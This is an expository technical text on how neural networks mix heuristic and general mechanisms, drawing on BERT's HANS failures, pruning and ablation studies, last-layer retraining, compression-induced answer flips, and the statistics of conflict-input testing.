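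The analysis focused on the four types of HANS pair that BERT handled best, with 1,000 examples of each. BERT's accuracy on MNLI leveled off early in training, while its accuracy on these pairs began to rise much later. This looks like grokking, so a general subnetwork may have gradually replaced a heuristic one.

To find subnetworks, Bhaskar and colleagues used a method called structured pruning:

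1. Freeze the trained weights and give every attention head and every block of neurons a mask value. A value of 1 keeps the component, and a value of 0 replaces its output with its average over the training data.
2. Allow values between 0 and 1, and adjust them by gradient descent so that the pruned model's predicted probabilities stay close to the full model's. A penalty pushes the mask toward a chosen fraction of removed components.
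3. Round each value to 0 or 1.

They repeated this 12 times with different random seeds. The procedure could remove blocks of neurons but never did, so the subnetworks differed only in their attention heads.

With a pruning target of 50%, all 12 subnetworks scored within 3% of the full model on MNLI, but their scores on HANS differed widely. On pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with "The actor ran", accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork that reached 50.2% scored only 19.5% on pairs that swap subject and object. Another scored 41.4% on the swapped pairs but 18.0% on the "if" pairs. Pruning had therefore preserved different parts of the model's ability to resist the heuristic, and an ordinary test like MNLI could not show which parts each subnetwork kept.

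One subnetwork, with about half the full model's components, did better on the "if" pairs than the full model, which scored 33.0%. Some of the removed heads must have pushed the full model toward the heuristic on those sentences. With a removal target of 70%, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on nearly every type of HANS pair.

The results so far could fit the competing sparse and dense subnetworks that Merrill and colleagues found in parity networks, but two other predictions of that account failed in BERT. The subnetworks had some units in common, and the number of units needed to reproduce the model's answers did not fall as it learned to generalize.

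Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalize at all. If 12 subnetworks each kept a random 30% of BERT's 144 heads, the expected number shared by all 12 would be 144 × 0.3¹², or less than 0.0001. The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks taken from the model just before it began to generalize. As accuracy on HANS rose, reproducing the model's answers on HANS required more components, while the number required for MNLI stayed about the same.

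Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them direct attention between words that appear in both sentences, which is useful for a word-overlap heuristic. Others attend to neighboring words or to the marker between the sentences. If the core only carried out the heuristic, removing it should improve accuracy on HANS. The table shows the results of ablating three early heads from the core.

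| Test | Full model | Three heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 86.7% | 3.6% |
| HANS, misleading prepositional phrase | 73.5% | 11.1% |
| HANS, second sentence follows "if" in the first | 33.0% | 20.1% |
| HANS, second sentence follows a verb such as "believed" | 33.4% | 4.7% |

Ablating just one of these heads lowered accuracy on the swapped pairs from 86.7% to 45.4%. The general mechanism apparently depends on the output of heads that also serve the heuristic. This makes sense because a model must match the repeated words "doctor" and "president" before it can detect that they have changed places.

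The heads in the core differ in their effects, though. Ablating one of the later heads raised accuracy on all four types of HANS pair, by between 0.7 and 4.6 percentage points. Ablating another raised accuracy on the "if" pairs by about 8 points but slightly lowered it on the swapped pairs. So a few heads seem to contribute more to the heuristic than to the general mechanism, but removing them brings only small gains and lowers MNLI accuracy by about two points.

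BERT therefore meets only half of the second condition for partial adoption. Removing the additional heads leaves a network that follows the heuristic, but removing the core doesn't leave one that follows the general rule. The study compared whole heads and left all blocks of neurons in place, so the neurons inside those blocks might still be more clearly split between the two mechanisms than the heads are.

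The team found a similar core of eight heads in a BERT model trained to recognize questions with the same meaning, and five of the eight were also in the first core. The results were similar for RoBERTa and GPT-2. The team cautions that models with 7 billion or more weights may learn to generalize differently.

The dependence can also go in the other direction. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two reasoning tasks in which 5% of the training answers were wrong. One task was adding four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires working out that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen.

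The model first learned the general rule for addition. By step 4,000, it gave the right answer to nearly all the mislabeled training sums, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to memorize the wrong answers. This order is the reverse of grokking, where memorization comes first.

The finished models still computed part of the right answer before producing a memorized one. Du and colleagues applied the addition model's final output step to earlier layers to read their predictions. At layer 2, the predicted first digit was correct for about half of the mislabeled sums and matched the memorized digit for about a tenth. At layer 3, it matched the memorized digit almost every time.

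A model can compute something without using it, so the team also removed from the internal state any information a linear classifier could use to identify the person in the middle of the chain, such as Drew. A model that looked up a wrong answer from the wording of the question would not need this information, but the memorized answers became much less likely. The effect on correct answers to new questions was even larger. The heads and neuron blocks needed for correct answers also appeared to be a subset of those needed for memorized ones.

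In the addition model, memorization changed existing neurons only slightly. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorized the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, whose real sum is 7564. On this input, the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18 during memorization, while its general pattern stayed much the same. Restoring the earlier activity, layer by layer, sharply weakened the memorized answers and left performance on new sums almost unchanged.

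A researcher could therefore remove the memorization by restoring how these neurons used to respond, but ablating them would also damage addition. The evidence comes from models with only four or eight layers. The team also warns that much higher rates of wrong answers would eventually destroy the general mechanism.

BERT built its general mechanism on a heuristic it had learned first, and these transformers built memorization on a general mechanism they had learned first. Perhaps training tends to reuse whatever a network has already learned. The networks of Qiu and colleagues instead learned the true rule mostly with neurons they had not used for the cue. But the cue depended on different input positions from the rule, so the cue's neurons computed nothing that the rule could use.

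### Mixtures that depend on the input

Even if a researcher can identify every mechanism in a model, their relative importance may change from one input to the next. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models look up facts in a prompt. Suppose a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. The model could find the answer in three ways:

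- The *positional* mechanism notes that Tim is in the fourth clause and takes the food from the fourth clause.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the food linked to the name Tim.
- The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to the word "tea" itself, which the model set up earlier in its processing.

All three mechanisms give the same answer here, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them. To separate them with an interchange intervention, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt that asked about Ann, who now came second and loved pie. They then copied the internal state at the last word of that prompt into the run on the original prompt. The positional mechanism should now give "jam", from the original prompt's second clause. The lexical mechanism should give "ale", which the original prompt links to Ann, and the reflexive mechanism should give "pie".

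With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism almost solely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, its signal was spread over several neighboring clauses. It accounted for only about 20% of the answers there, and the other two mechanisms became more important. Of these two, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its clause, as in "Who loves tea?", and on the lexical one when it came last. This general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

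To see whether the three mechanisms together explain the model's behavior, they built a simple combined model. It gives each clause *i* in the list a logit:

**positional weight × bell curve around clause P + lexical weight if i = L + reflexive weight if i = R**

P, L and R are the clauses that the three mechanisms point to. The lexical and reflexive weights depend on where those clauses are in the list, and the width of the bell curve depends on P. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the behavior of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then tested the fit on held-out combinations of P, L and R.

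The combined model scored an average of 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. A model with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by giving every clause the same probability. Removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first in a clause, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 when it came last.

These scores are averages over many interventions, so they don't show how the model answered each prompt. The mixture also changed when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the clauses. The lexical mechanism weakened as the text grew longer. With 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

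Some earlier studies had tested only two or three clauses, where the positional mechanism explains the answers well. Others found the mechanism in lists of seven, where it predicted the models' behavior poorly. Measuring the share of inputs it explains on very short lists would therefore give a badly wrong estimate for long ones. The experiments don't show whether the mechanisms use separate units, because each intervention replaced the whole internal state at the last word. The three mechanisms could rely on the same heads even when they point to different clauses.

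### How often the units are separate

None of these studies found two sets of units in a language model that meet the full definition of partial adoption. This is limited evidence against separate units, because most of the experiments could not have found them. Shifting neurons can reveal a switch, and editing weight directions or replacing a whole internal state can reveal two mechanisms. But none of these methods shows that one mechanism would work without the other's units.

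The work on BERT and the small reasoning transformers is more informative because it compared the units that each mechanism needs. It found that each mechanism shared a substantial portion of its units with the other. Separate units are therefore probably the exception when a heuristic and a general mechanism need the same intermediate results, as they often do in language. They are more plausible when the heuristic relies on a cue that has nothing to do with the task, such as a formatting mark that happened to accompany most of the right answers in training.

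The studies discussed here of models with billions of weights show that several mechanisms can be active at once, and that researchers can weaken one and largely spare another. They do not establish what fraction of the units belongs to each mechanism, so that question remains open for models of this size. The fraction has no single value if some attention heads serve both mechanisms, because each shared head could be counted toward both or neither.

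## How behavioral tests misread a mixed network

A network's answers on a behavioral test depend on how strongly each mechanism influences the output, not on how anyone counts the units. A simple model of these contributions can therefore show what goes wrong when people read a test score as a measure of the mechanism.

### A worked model

Suppose a network chooses between two answers. Its margin on an input is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, so the network is right whenever the margin is above zero. The general mechanism, with share of contribution p, pushes toward the right answer. The heuristic, with share 1 − p, pushes toward whichever answer its cue indicates. On an agreement input, where the cue indicates the right answer, the average margin is p + (1 − p) = 1. On a conflict input, where the cue indicates the wrong answer, the average margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p −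 1.

Real inputs vary, since some animals are partly hidden and some backgrounds are faint. Let the margins follow a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Accuracy on conflict inputs is then

**F((2p − 1) / 0.2)**

where F(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its center. On agreement inputs, the average margin is five standard deviations above zero, so the network is practically always right. The table shows the results for a test in which 10% of the inputs are conflict inputs.

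| Share of the general mechanism (p) | Accuracy on conflict inputs | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 98.4% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Neither the total score nor accuracy on conflict inputs equals the share of the general mechanism. A network with none of the mechanism still has a total score of 90%. Accuracy on conflict inputs rises by 68 percentage points between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, but by only about 0.1 percentage points between p = 0.8 and p = 1.

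Agreement inputs make up nine tenths of this test. Their average margin is 1 for every value of p, so they give no information about the mechanism, and adding more of them would not help.

When scores are near the ceiling, even the conflict inputs do little to distinguish one network from another. A test with 1,000 inputs contains 100 conflict inputs, and a network with p = 0.8 has an 87% chance of getting all of them right. It would then score the same as a network with p = 1.

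A tester also can't calculate p from accuracy on conflict inputs without knowing how much the margins vary. A network with p = 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4 gets 84% of conflict inputs right, the same as the network with p = 0.6 in the table. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) makes the general point that a score does not identify a property if two systems can have the same score but differ in that property.

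The model assumes that the two contributions add up, which is roughly true of at least one real classifier. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks trained on Waterbirds, whose images combine a photograph of a bird with a separate background. They ran a network on the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The logits for the bird and the background added up to nearly the logits for the full image. The assumption is less plausible for a network like BERT, whose general mechanism uses the output of the heuristic's heads.

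### A pass read as full adoption

The most common misreading is to take a good score on an ordinary test as evidence that the network follows the general mechanism. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, show that networks with nearly the same score on such a test can generalize very differently. They trained BERT on MNLI sentence pairs 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. The pruned subnetworks of a single BERT model, described earlier, differed in much the same way.

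A test that targets a specific ability can also mislead if it contains only agreement inputs. In one part of HANS, networks must judge whether "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". It does, and the 100 networks almost always got such examples right. But when the right answer was no, as with "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", average accuracy was 1%, and the best network reached only 4%. A test with only the first kind of example might have led readers to conclude that BERT understands the passive.

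A network can score almost perfectly on conflict inputs and still rely partly on a heuristic, which can affect its accuracy when conditions change. Suppose fog halves the general mechanism's contribution in the worked model but not the heuristic's. At p = 0.8, the average margin on conflict inputs falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and accuracy drops from 99.9% to 84%. At p = 1, accuracy drops only to 99.4%, even though the two networks score almost the same on clear images.

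### A failure read as absence

The opposite error is to conclude from a low score that the network has no general mechanism. In the worked model, a network with p = 0.4 gets 16% of conflict inputs right, although the general mechanism provides 40% of the total contribution.

Kirichenko and colleagues found an example in image classifiers. They removed all conflict inputs from the Waterbirds training data, so that every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The trained network got only 38.4% right in its worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. But when the same birds were on a plain gray background, its worst-group accuracy was 94%. A network trained only on birds with gray backgrounds got 95.5%.

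The worked model shows how one network can produce both results. Removing the cue removes the heuristic's contribution, so the average margin becomes p instead of 2p − 1. If the spread of the margins stays the same, a network with p = 0.4 gets 98% of inputs without the cue right.

Kirichenko and colleagues then tested whether they could make the network use the bird on ordinary images. They used last-layer retraining, which Qiu and colleagues later applied to their own networks, with a small set of examples in which every group was equally common. They trained the new layer on each of ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also penalized the size of the weights, which discouraged reliance on irrelevant features. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

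| Dataset and misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair color), gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI, negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

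The average fell in every case because the cue had helped on the agreement inputs, which were more common. A developer choosing between the two versions by their ordinary score would have kept the one that depended more on the cue.

The effect was even larger on handwritten digits with color as the cue. When color matched the answer in every training example, the original network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, and retraining raised it to 77.3%.

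However, retraining can also teach a network something new. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, then retrained its last layer to tell coats from dresses. It reached 92.1% accuracy, although the frozen layers had never seen clothing. They also retrained networks that had first learned from images showing both a digit and a garment, where the garment determined the answer and the digit was the cue. These networks did better than the control when the digit had predicted the garment correctly in 95% or 99% of training images. They did no better when it had done so in all of them, so in that case success after retraining is poor evidence that the network had already learned to recognize clothing.

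Earlier training can also supply the features. The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, and a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy once it had a new last layer. In a network without ImageNet pretraining, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The network in the main experiment could clearly recognize the birds, but most of that ability probably did not come from the Waterbirds data.

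Later work found cases where retraining recovers only part of the general mechanism. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined digits with photographs so that one digit always appeared with a car or a cat and another with a truck or a dog. On new combinations, the network used the digit to narrow the answer to two options and the photograph to choose between them. When dogs appeared with the digit for cars and cats, it labeled 99% of them as cats. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, still below the 87.75% of a network trained on the photographs alone. Even before retraining, the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, so its low accuracy alone didn't show which distinctions it could make and which it couldn't.

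*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign training cases had a colored patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without one from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can only change the weight on such a neuron, which scales both responses together. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) identifies the same limit in other image networks.

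The useful information may also be missing from the last layer but present in earlier ones. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests by retraining on features from all layers. If last-layer retraining fails, that therefore doesn't prove the network lacks the information either.

### Averages that hide opposite results

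A network may mostly follow the general mechanism on some kinds of conflict input and the heuristic on others. Suppose it follows the general mechanism 80% of the time on one half of the conflict inputs and 20% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy on them is 50%, the same as that of a network that follows the general mechanism half the time on every kind. But a tester who knows the kind of input can predict with 80% accuracy whether the first network will answer correctly, and with only 50% accuracy for the second.

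The 100 BERT networks that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS scored about 98% on pairs where the heuristics give the right answer and 15% where they give the wrong one. Averaged over all the pairs and networks, accuracy was about 57%. This is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the average alone could wrongly suggest that the networks were guessing.

The results on conflict inputs also varied sharply. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* includes pairs that begin with "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", which implies neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. The paper's BERT model correctly rejected conclusions taken from the "if" clause 49% of the time and those taken from the main clause 0% of the time. It may have learned something about the clause right after "if", but it had not learned what a conditional sentence means. Averaging the two scores would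 make it look as if the model had learned a weak version of the general rule.

Reporting every subcase separately solves much of this problem, but only for differences the tester thought of. Averages over training runs need the same care, as in Manir and Rupa's grokking experiment.

### A sudden rise read as sudden learning

In the worked model, a score can jump during training without any sudden change inside the network, so a jump alone does not show that the network has just learned the general mechanism. If p rises steadily from 0 to 1, accuracy on conflict inputs is only 2% when p reaches 0.3 but 98% when it reaches 0.7, so nearly the whole rise takes place in two fifths of the training time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general cause, which is that a test that counts only whether a quantity is above a threshold can make a gradual change look sudden.

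Grokking is a well-studied real example. Nanda and colleagues knew which waves the general mechanism used in their modular-addition network, so they could track it separately from memorization. One measure, restricted loss, keeps only the general mechanism's part of the output. Another, excluded loss, removes that part and measures how well the rest fits the training examples. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the same approach to related tasks and divides training into three overlapping phases:

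1. The network memorizes the training examples, and excluded loss falls.
2. The general mechanism forms. Excluded loss rises again, and restricted loss has begun to fall by the end of this phase.
3. The network sheds the memorized answers, and only now does test accuracy rise steeply.

The jump in accuracy therefore comes well after the general mechanism has started to form. Semi-grokking, where the rise stops partway, is no easier to interpret from the score. These measures also give testers no easy early warning. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network.

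Some jumps in performance do not come from a scoring threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports tests of many networks trained to add, using numbers of lengths they had not seen in training. The networks fell into separate groups of good and bad performers, even when scored with a continuous measure of error instead of a count of exactly right answers. This result shows real differences between networks, but not how quickly any one of them learned.

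A smooth curve can also mislead. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) found abrupt improvements on small groups of examples that were not visible in the average loss. A score can even fall while a model improves overall. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a small Pythia language model on a task where it had to choose between two names. Accuracy fell below chance and later recovered, but the model's loss on ordinary text improved throughout, from 3.734 at step 1,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000. This dip would be expected if the model learned to copy a name before it learned to suppress the wrong one. In any two-choice task, a score below chance suggests that the network has learned something, because a network that had learned nothing would score about 50%.

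### An unchanged score after compression

Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, for example by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. If the benchmark score stays the same, they may conclude that the model works as before.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that many individual answers can change even when the overall score barely does. Some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these "flips" largely cancel out. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how common this is in 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its compressed version. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of answers that flipped was 12%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, and some answers flipped in 128 of those.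 In the most extreme of these cases, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right.

The worked model shows why a mixed network could be especially prone to changing its answers under compression while its accuracy stays the same. At p = 0.5, the average margin on conflict inputs is zero, so small disturbances change many answers. If compression adds random noise with the same spread as the margins, a quarter of the answers on conflict inputs flip, but accuracy stays at 50%. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would flip none. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) discusses a proposal that quantization shrinks margins in roughly this way. If so, any flips would have to come from departures from uniform shrinkage.

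The flips show that an identical score is weak evidence of identical behavior, and so even weaker evidence of an identical mechanism. But they do not measure the mechanism, because noise can flip answers without changing p, and compression could lower p from 1 to 0.8 with hardly any flips. The benchmarks in Singh's data also do not separate agreement inputs from conflict inputs.

### Building conflict inputs

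Good conflict inputs reduce most of these errors. The first step in creating them is to state the heuristic precisely enough that it gives an answer for every input. The word-overlap heuristic behind HANS meets this condition. HANS consists of sentence pairs where that heuristic fails, generated by filling templates with different words.

Only the general mechanism should be able to solve a conflict input, so the tester has to remove other ways to get it right. The HANS dataset avoids pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", because a network could reject the second sentence for being implausible. It uses nouns that can sensibly be the subject or object of the same verbs.

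The tester also needs to rule out other reasons for failure. HANS used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in the relevant constructions, so that BERT had a fair chance to learn them. On some of the HANS pairs, linguists got 97% right and online workers 76%, and the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no. The pairs were therefore hard for some people, but their errors were not lopsided like BERT's. Scoring rules can cause failures too. When Singh changed only how a program extracted the final answer from one model's output, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

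Conflict inputs need matching agreement inputs, because a network could otherwise pass the conflict part of HANS by always answering no. It also helps if the heuristic predicts one particular wrong answer out of many, because the test can then measure how often the network's answers match the heuristic's, which accuracy alone does not show. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) added a cue that always matched the answer in training, then tested on inputs where this no longer held. In one task, accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, and 92.7% of the answers followed the cue. In another, accuracy was 1%, but only 79.7% of the answers followed the cue, so the network must sometimes have done something else.

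Once developers train on conflict inputs, those inputs become less useful as a test. BERT did very well on HANS after training on 30,000 similar pairs. But when the training set left out passive pairs whose right answer was yes, BERT got 0% of such pairs right. Training still included many passive pairs whose right answer was no, so BERT had probably learned to answer no to every passive.

Instead of using templates, testers can edit existing inputs so that only the cue changes. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to make such edits. If an edit leaves the right answer unchanged but changes the network's answer, the cue must have had an effect, and the tester does not need to know which answer is right. But edits can introduce new cues. The skin-lesion data had no malignant cases with a patch,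 so Le and colleagues added patches to images. After retraining, the network's accuracy on these images was 98.6%, higher than in any other group, possibly because it could detect the editing.

Testers can also remove a cue, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with gray backgrounds, instead of setting it against the right answer. A careful tester would use both methods, because the choice between them can change the conclusion. Tests with conflicting cues had suggested that image networks depend mainly on texture, since they classified, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one cue at a time and found that the networks depended mostly on local shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that conflict tests show which cue a network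 follows when cues conflict, not how much it depends on each in ordinary recognition.

### How many conflict inputs

The number of conflict inputs needed depends on what the tester wants to show. These figures come from standard statistical formulas.

| Goal | Conflict inputs needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate an accuracy near 50% to within 5 percentage points | 385 |
| Estimate an accuracy near 50% to within 2 percentage points | 2,401 |
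| Show that the error rate is below 1%, if the network makes no errors | 299 |
| Show that the error rate is below 0.1%, if the network makes no errors | 2,995 |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error at p = 0.8 in the worked model | 2,218 |

The first four rows are for 95% confidence. If 10% of the inputs in an ordinary test are conflict inputs, the tester would need ten times as many inputs in total. The numbers apply to each subcase separately, so estimating accuracy to within 5 points on each of 30 subcases takes 11,550 inputs.

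Comparing two versions of a model requires a different calculation. Singh gives a formula for the number of inputs needed to show that their accuracies differ by less than a margin m. For a 5% risk of wrongly declaring them equivalent and an 80% chance of success if they really are equally accurate, it is approximately

**n = 6.18 d / m²**

where d is the fraction of inputs that only one version gets right. With d = 12% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the tester needs 1,855 inputs. If the tester cares about the mechanism, all of them should be conflict inputs.

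These calculations assume that the inputs are independent samples of the cases of interest. A thousand sentences from one template, with only the nouns changed, may provide little more information than a handful. The last row of the first table also assumes that every answer label is correct. At p = 0.8, the network makes about one error in 740 conflict inputs, so even a few wrong labels would hide the difference from p = 1.

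### Heuristics nobody has named

All of this requires the tester to know the heuristic. Suppose a network has a general mechanism with a share of 0.3, a known heuristic with a share of 0.2, and an unknown heuristic with a share of 0.5. The tester builds inputs on which the known cue is wrong, but the unknown cue is still right on nearly all of them. The average margin is 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the network gets 99.9% right. A network with only one heuristic and a general mechanism with a share of p = 0.8 would get the same result.

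If the unknown cue alone is wrong, accuracy falls to 50%. If both cues are wrong, it falls to 2%. Testing more inputs with only the known cue reversed would never reveal this, because the unknown cue is still correct in all of them. Kirichenko and colleagues mention that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays used metal tokens that particular hospitals placed in the scans, a real cue that would be easy to miss.

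Last-layer retraining has the same weakness. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that it works mainly because the retraining data are better balanced across groups. Retraining did no better than ordinary training when the group balance matched that of the original data. But balancing the groups requires knowing what they are, and labeling them can be expensive.

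Testing on data from a new source can help, because several cues may stop predicting the label at once, including cues no one has identified. For example, X-rays from a hospital that uses no metal tokens would expose a network that depends on the tokens. But a good score would still be ambiguous, since an unknown cue might also work on the new data.

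## Estimating how much of a network follows each mechanism

A researcher who can examine a network's units doesn't have to infer its mechanisms from test scores. But a statement such as "60% of the network follows the general mechanism" could refer to any of three quantities:

- *Share of units*: the fraction of units, by count, that follow the mechanism.
- *Share of contribution*: the fraction of the total effect on the output that comes from those units.
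- *Share of inputs*: the fraction of inputs on which the mechanism decides the answer.

Suppose a layer has 100 units. Thirty follow the general mechanism and have an output weight of 2, and seventy follow the heuristic and have an output weight of 0.5. If all units are equally active, the general units support their answer with a total weight of 60, and the heuristic units support theirs with a total weight of 35. The general mechanism then has 30% of the units but makes 63% of the contribution (60/95), so the network gives the general mechanism's answer on every input where the two disagree.

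The table shows the general mechanism's shares in this case and after two changes in the units' activity.

| Situation | Units | Contribution | Conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units equally active | 30% | 63% | 100% |
| Heuristic units twice as active on a fifth of conflict inputs | 30% | 59% | 80% |
| General units half as active on all inputs | 30% | 46% | 0% |

The last column covers only conflict inputs. On an agreement input, both groups push toward the same answer and either alone would be enough to produce it, so the answer can't be clearly attributed to one of them.

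### Counting units

To count units, a researcher needs a score for how well each unit matches each rule. This is easy in the networks of Qiu and colleagues, where the core feature and the cue depend on separate input positions. A neuron's two scores can be its total weights on the two sets of positions.

In most networks, the researcher has to compare each unit's activity with what each rule would output. The comparison should include many conflict inputs, where the rules disagree. If two yes-or-no rules agree on 90% of inputs, a unit that follows the heuristic perfectly still has a correlation of 0.8 with the general rule. The correlation drops to zero if the rules agree on half the inputs.

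The score should also allow for chance overlap. Nikankin and colleagues used the same 60% overlap threshold for common and rare patterns. An unrelated neuron would reach about 50% by chance on a pattern that fits half of all prompts, but only about 1% on a pattern that fits one prompt in a hundred. A fairer score is (overlap − chance) / (1 − chance), which turns an overlap of 60% into 0.2 for the common pattern and about 0.6 for the rare one.

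Their method also lets one neuron match several patterns, which matters here because some neurons may serve both mechanisms. Plotting the two scores on separate axes distinguishes neurons that serve both mechanisms, which score high on both axes, from neurons that serve neither, which lie near the origin. Subtracting one score from the other would put both kinds near zero.

After setting those units aside, the researcher can fit a mixture of two bell curves to the difference *s* between the scores of the remaining units:

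**π · N(s; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − π) · N(s; μ₂, σ₂)**

N is a bell curve with center μ and standard deviation σ, and π is the share of these units that follow the general mechanism. The usual fitting procedure starts with a guess for π and the curves and calculates the probability that each unit belongs to each curve. It then uses those probabilities to update the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

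This procedure gives a value for the share π even if the scores form a single broad peak, so the researcher should check that two curves fit clearly better than one. Rubin and colleagues' theory predicts separate peaks in its mixed phase, but real networks may not have them. Without separate peaks, π mostly reflects where the researcher puts the cutoff between the two mechanisms.

As with the Waterbirds neurons, the share also depends on which units the researcher includes in the total. In the modular-addition networks of *Grokking Can Be Steered*, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average size. If all the others followed the general mechanism, its share would be 67% of the layer but 100% of the neurons in use. In a language model with 30 million weights, the nearly unused fraction was 24% with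 one form of weight decay and 0.9% with another. Researchers should therefore report how many units are nearly unused, and how many match both rules or neither.

The margin of error depends on the claim. A claim about one network has no sampling error if the researcher has scored every unit, but the method may have put some units in the wrong group. If it misplaces a tenth of each kind, a true share of 30% will appear as 34%. Scoring the units again on new inputs shows how many change groups. A claim about all networks trained in a certain way also requires several training runs.

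### Participation and competition

A count treats a unit with a tiny output weight the same as one with a large weight. The *participation ratio* takes the size of the weights into account:

**(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / (n · (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²))**

Here aⱼ is the size of unit j's outgoing weights. The ratio is 1 if all *n* units have weights of equal size and 1/n if only one unit has nonzero weights. Multiplying it by *n* gives an effective number of units. In the 100-unit example, the ratio is 95² / (100 × 137.5) = 0.66, so the layer has the equivalent of 66 equally weighted units.

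The ratio would also be 0.66 if all 100 units followed the general mechanism with the same weights, because it measures how many units take part in the computation, not how many follow each mechanism.

*Grokking Can Be Steered*, by Sager and colleagues, shows how much participation can vary in networks that use the same algorithm. They trained networks on sums modulo 31 and found that ordinary training gives some neurons much less credit than others. A neuron's *credit* is the size of the training signal for its input weights. If the credit is small compared with weight decay, the neuron's weights shrink until it contributes almost nothing. The researchers therefore rescaled the signals to give every neuron in the first hidden layer equal credit, without changing any signal's direction.

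They calculated the participation ratio in three ways, using different values for aⱼ.

| Value used for each neuron | Ordinary training | Equalized credit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Outgoing weights times average activity | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Average effect of removal on the right answer's logit | 0.42 | 0.80 |

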